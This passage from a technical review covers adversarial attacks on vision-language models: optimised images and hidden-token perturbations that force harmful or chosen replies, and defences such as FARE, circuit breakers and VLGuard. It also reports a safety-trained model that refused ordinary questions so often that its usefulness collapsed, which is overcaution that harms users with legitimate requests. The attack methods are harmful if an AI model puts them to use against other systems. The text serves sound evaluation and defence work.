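A hardened encoder can't protect visual tokens from an attacker who changes them after they leave the encoder. If the attacker replaces V with V′, the model's output is g(V′, q), which doesn't depend on the encoder. FARE and DAFT leave the projector and language model unchanged, so a V′ that forced a certain reply before the new encoder was installed will force the same reply afterwards. An attacker who instead adds a change to the existing tokens starts from slightly different values, but the language model is as sensitive to the change as before.

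Training the language model on attacked images, as in Double Visual Defense, changes g. But all the training images passed through the hardened encoder, which keeps their tokens close to normal ones, so there's little reason to expect the training to protect against vectors the encoder would never produce. An operator who sends tokens between machines still needs to authenticate them.

Training the language model to withstand perturbations of the hidden visual tokens V can in principle help against both pixel and hidden-token attacks, because every pixel attack also reaches the language model as a change in V. In practice, this training covers only the kinds of perturbation found by the search used during training.

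### Circuit breakers on Chameleon

Circuit breakers, a defence that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, retrain a model so that its internal states are diverted when it begins to produce harmful content, which makes the reply incoherent. Because the defence responds to the content the model is about to produce, it may not matter whether a text or an image prompted that content.

Rando and colleagues tested this on Chameleon, the model with a codebook, after protecting it with circuit breakers trained only on text. They built the attacks using the protected model's gradients.

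| Attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| One image per request, one-hot stand-in | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| One image per request, embedding stand-in | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| One image for all requests, embedding stand-in | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| Optimised text (GCG) | 63.8% | 10.0% |

The figures for single-request images come from tests with the stand-ins in place. Even without circuit breakers, the embedding version's images failed on the real tokeniser, so the drop from 70.0% to 3.8% doesn't measure protection against images that someone could upload. The drop is better evidence of protection against hidden vectors that no image can produce, where the defence worked well but not perfectly.

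Part of the improvement also comes from broken replies. Under the one-hot attack, the protected model refused 66.2% of requests and gave no harmful answers, so about a third of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Rando and colleagues say that circuit breakers often produced gibberish, and they didn't count replies with more than 15 special characters as successful attacks. Gibberish is an acceptable reply to a harmful request, but a product also needs to answer harmless questions, including ones with unusual images.

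The attacks optimised for a reply that starts with a phrase of agreement, as they did on the unprotected model. An adaptive attack, designed for this defence, would also try to keep the model's internal states close to those of a harmless reply. The 0.0% result is promising, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against such an attack.

### What a test result lets an evaluator conclude

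| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack on the output | A harmful image exists for this model, question and budget | This search found no such image |
| Encoder-targeted pixel attack | Small pixel changes can move the tokens a long way. Only the model's answers show whether that does harm | An attack on the output may still work |
| Hidden-token attack | The language model behaves badly on some vectors. An image that produces them may not exist | This search found no such vectors |

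A successful pixel attack is the easiest result to interpret, provided the evaluator saved the image as an ordinary file and ran it through the model's real preprocessing. A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* tested LLaVA with FARE against two attacks at 8/255. The average caption score was 39.0 under the first, a 100-step PGD variant that tried to suppress one correct caption. It fell to 13.0 under the second, which used several correct captions and then tried again, at higher numerical precision, on images that had resisted the earlier attempts.

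The same study retested defences that only add a warning or random text to the prompt. An earlier evaluation had found that they helped, but under the stronger attack they made little difference to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it worked much better, bringing ordinary LLaVA close to the robust models even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. But the noise didn't help against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, so an evaluator has to state what the attacker knew.

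Fu's comparison of defences for CLIP should be read with similar care. On photographs of pets, with pixel changes of up to 1/255, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 38.4% for TeCoA, which uses adversarial fine-tuning, and 77.2% for COLA, which corrects the image's features without retraining the model. Fu concludes that methods like COLA show more potential than adversarial fine-tuning. However, unless the attack took the correction step into account, the 77.2% is mainly evidence that COLA can undo attacks built for unprotected CLIP.

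Passing one kind of test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Safety training with VLGuard, a set of harmful images and questions with safe replies, cut the success rate of requests written in an image from 43% to 1% on two LLaVA models. Optimised images still succeeded 62% of the time, down from 67%.

A defense can lower an attack's success rate while making the model less useful. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make models output each of six chosen sentences, using ten images per sentence. At 16/255, the attack succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. TeCoA's captions were also worse, and the researchers suspect that it resists the attack partly by relying less on the image. When SafeMLLM's training left out ordinary questions, one model's usefulness score fell from 6.8 to 2.1 out of 10 because it refused so often.

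A model whose features shift only slightly in encoder-targeted tests can still be vulnerable to attacks on its text output. FARE's training reduces this shift, but in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an attack on the text output at 4/255 still cut its average caption score from 82.7 to 30.6.

A successful hidden-token attack demonstrates a weakness in a server that accepts ready-made embeddings. If a service accepts only images, the attack is a reason to look for an image with the same effect, and the evaluator shouldn't report a vulnerability to images until they find one.

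A failed hidden-token attack can be more informative than a failed pixel attack if it could change the tokens at least as much as permitted images do, but it still doesn't prove that those images are harmless. Relying on hidden perturbations alone is risky, since 31.5% of pixel attacks still succeeded against one of Weng and colleagues' models trained on them.

The number of attempts also limits what a test can show. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

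An evaluator should report only what the test showed. For the most robust version of Double Visual Defense, the report would say that two of 60 attempts to force a chosen sentence succeeded, with pixel changes of up to 16/255 and 5,000 search steps. Calling the model "robust to adversarial images" would claim far more than those 60 attempts can support.
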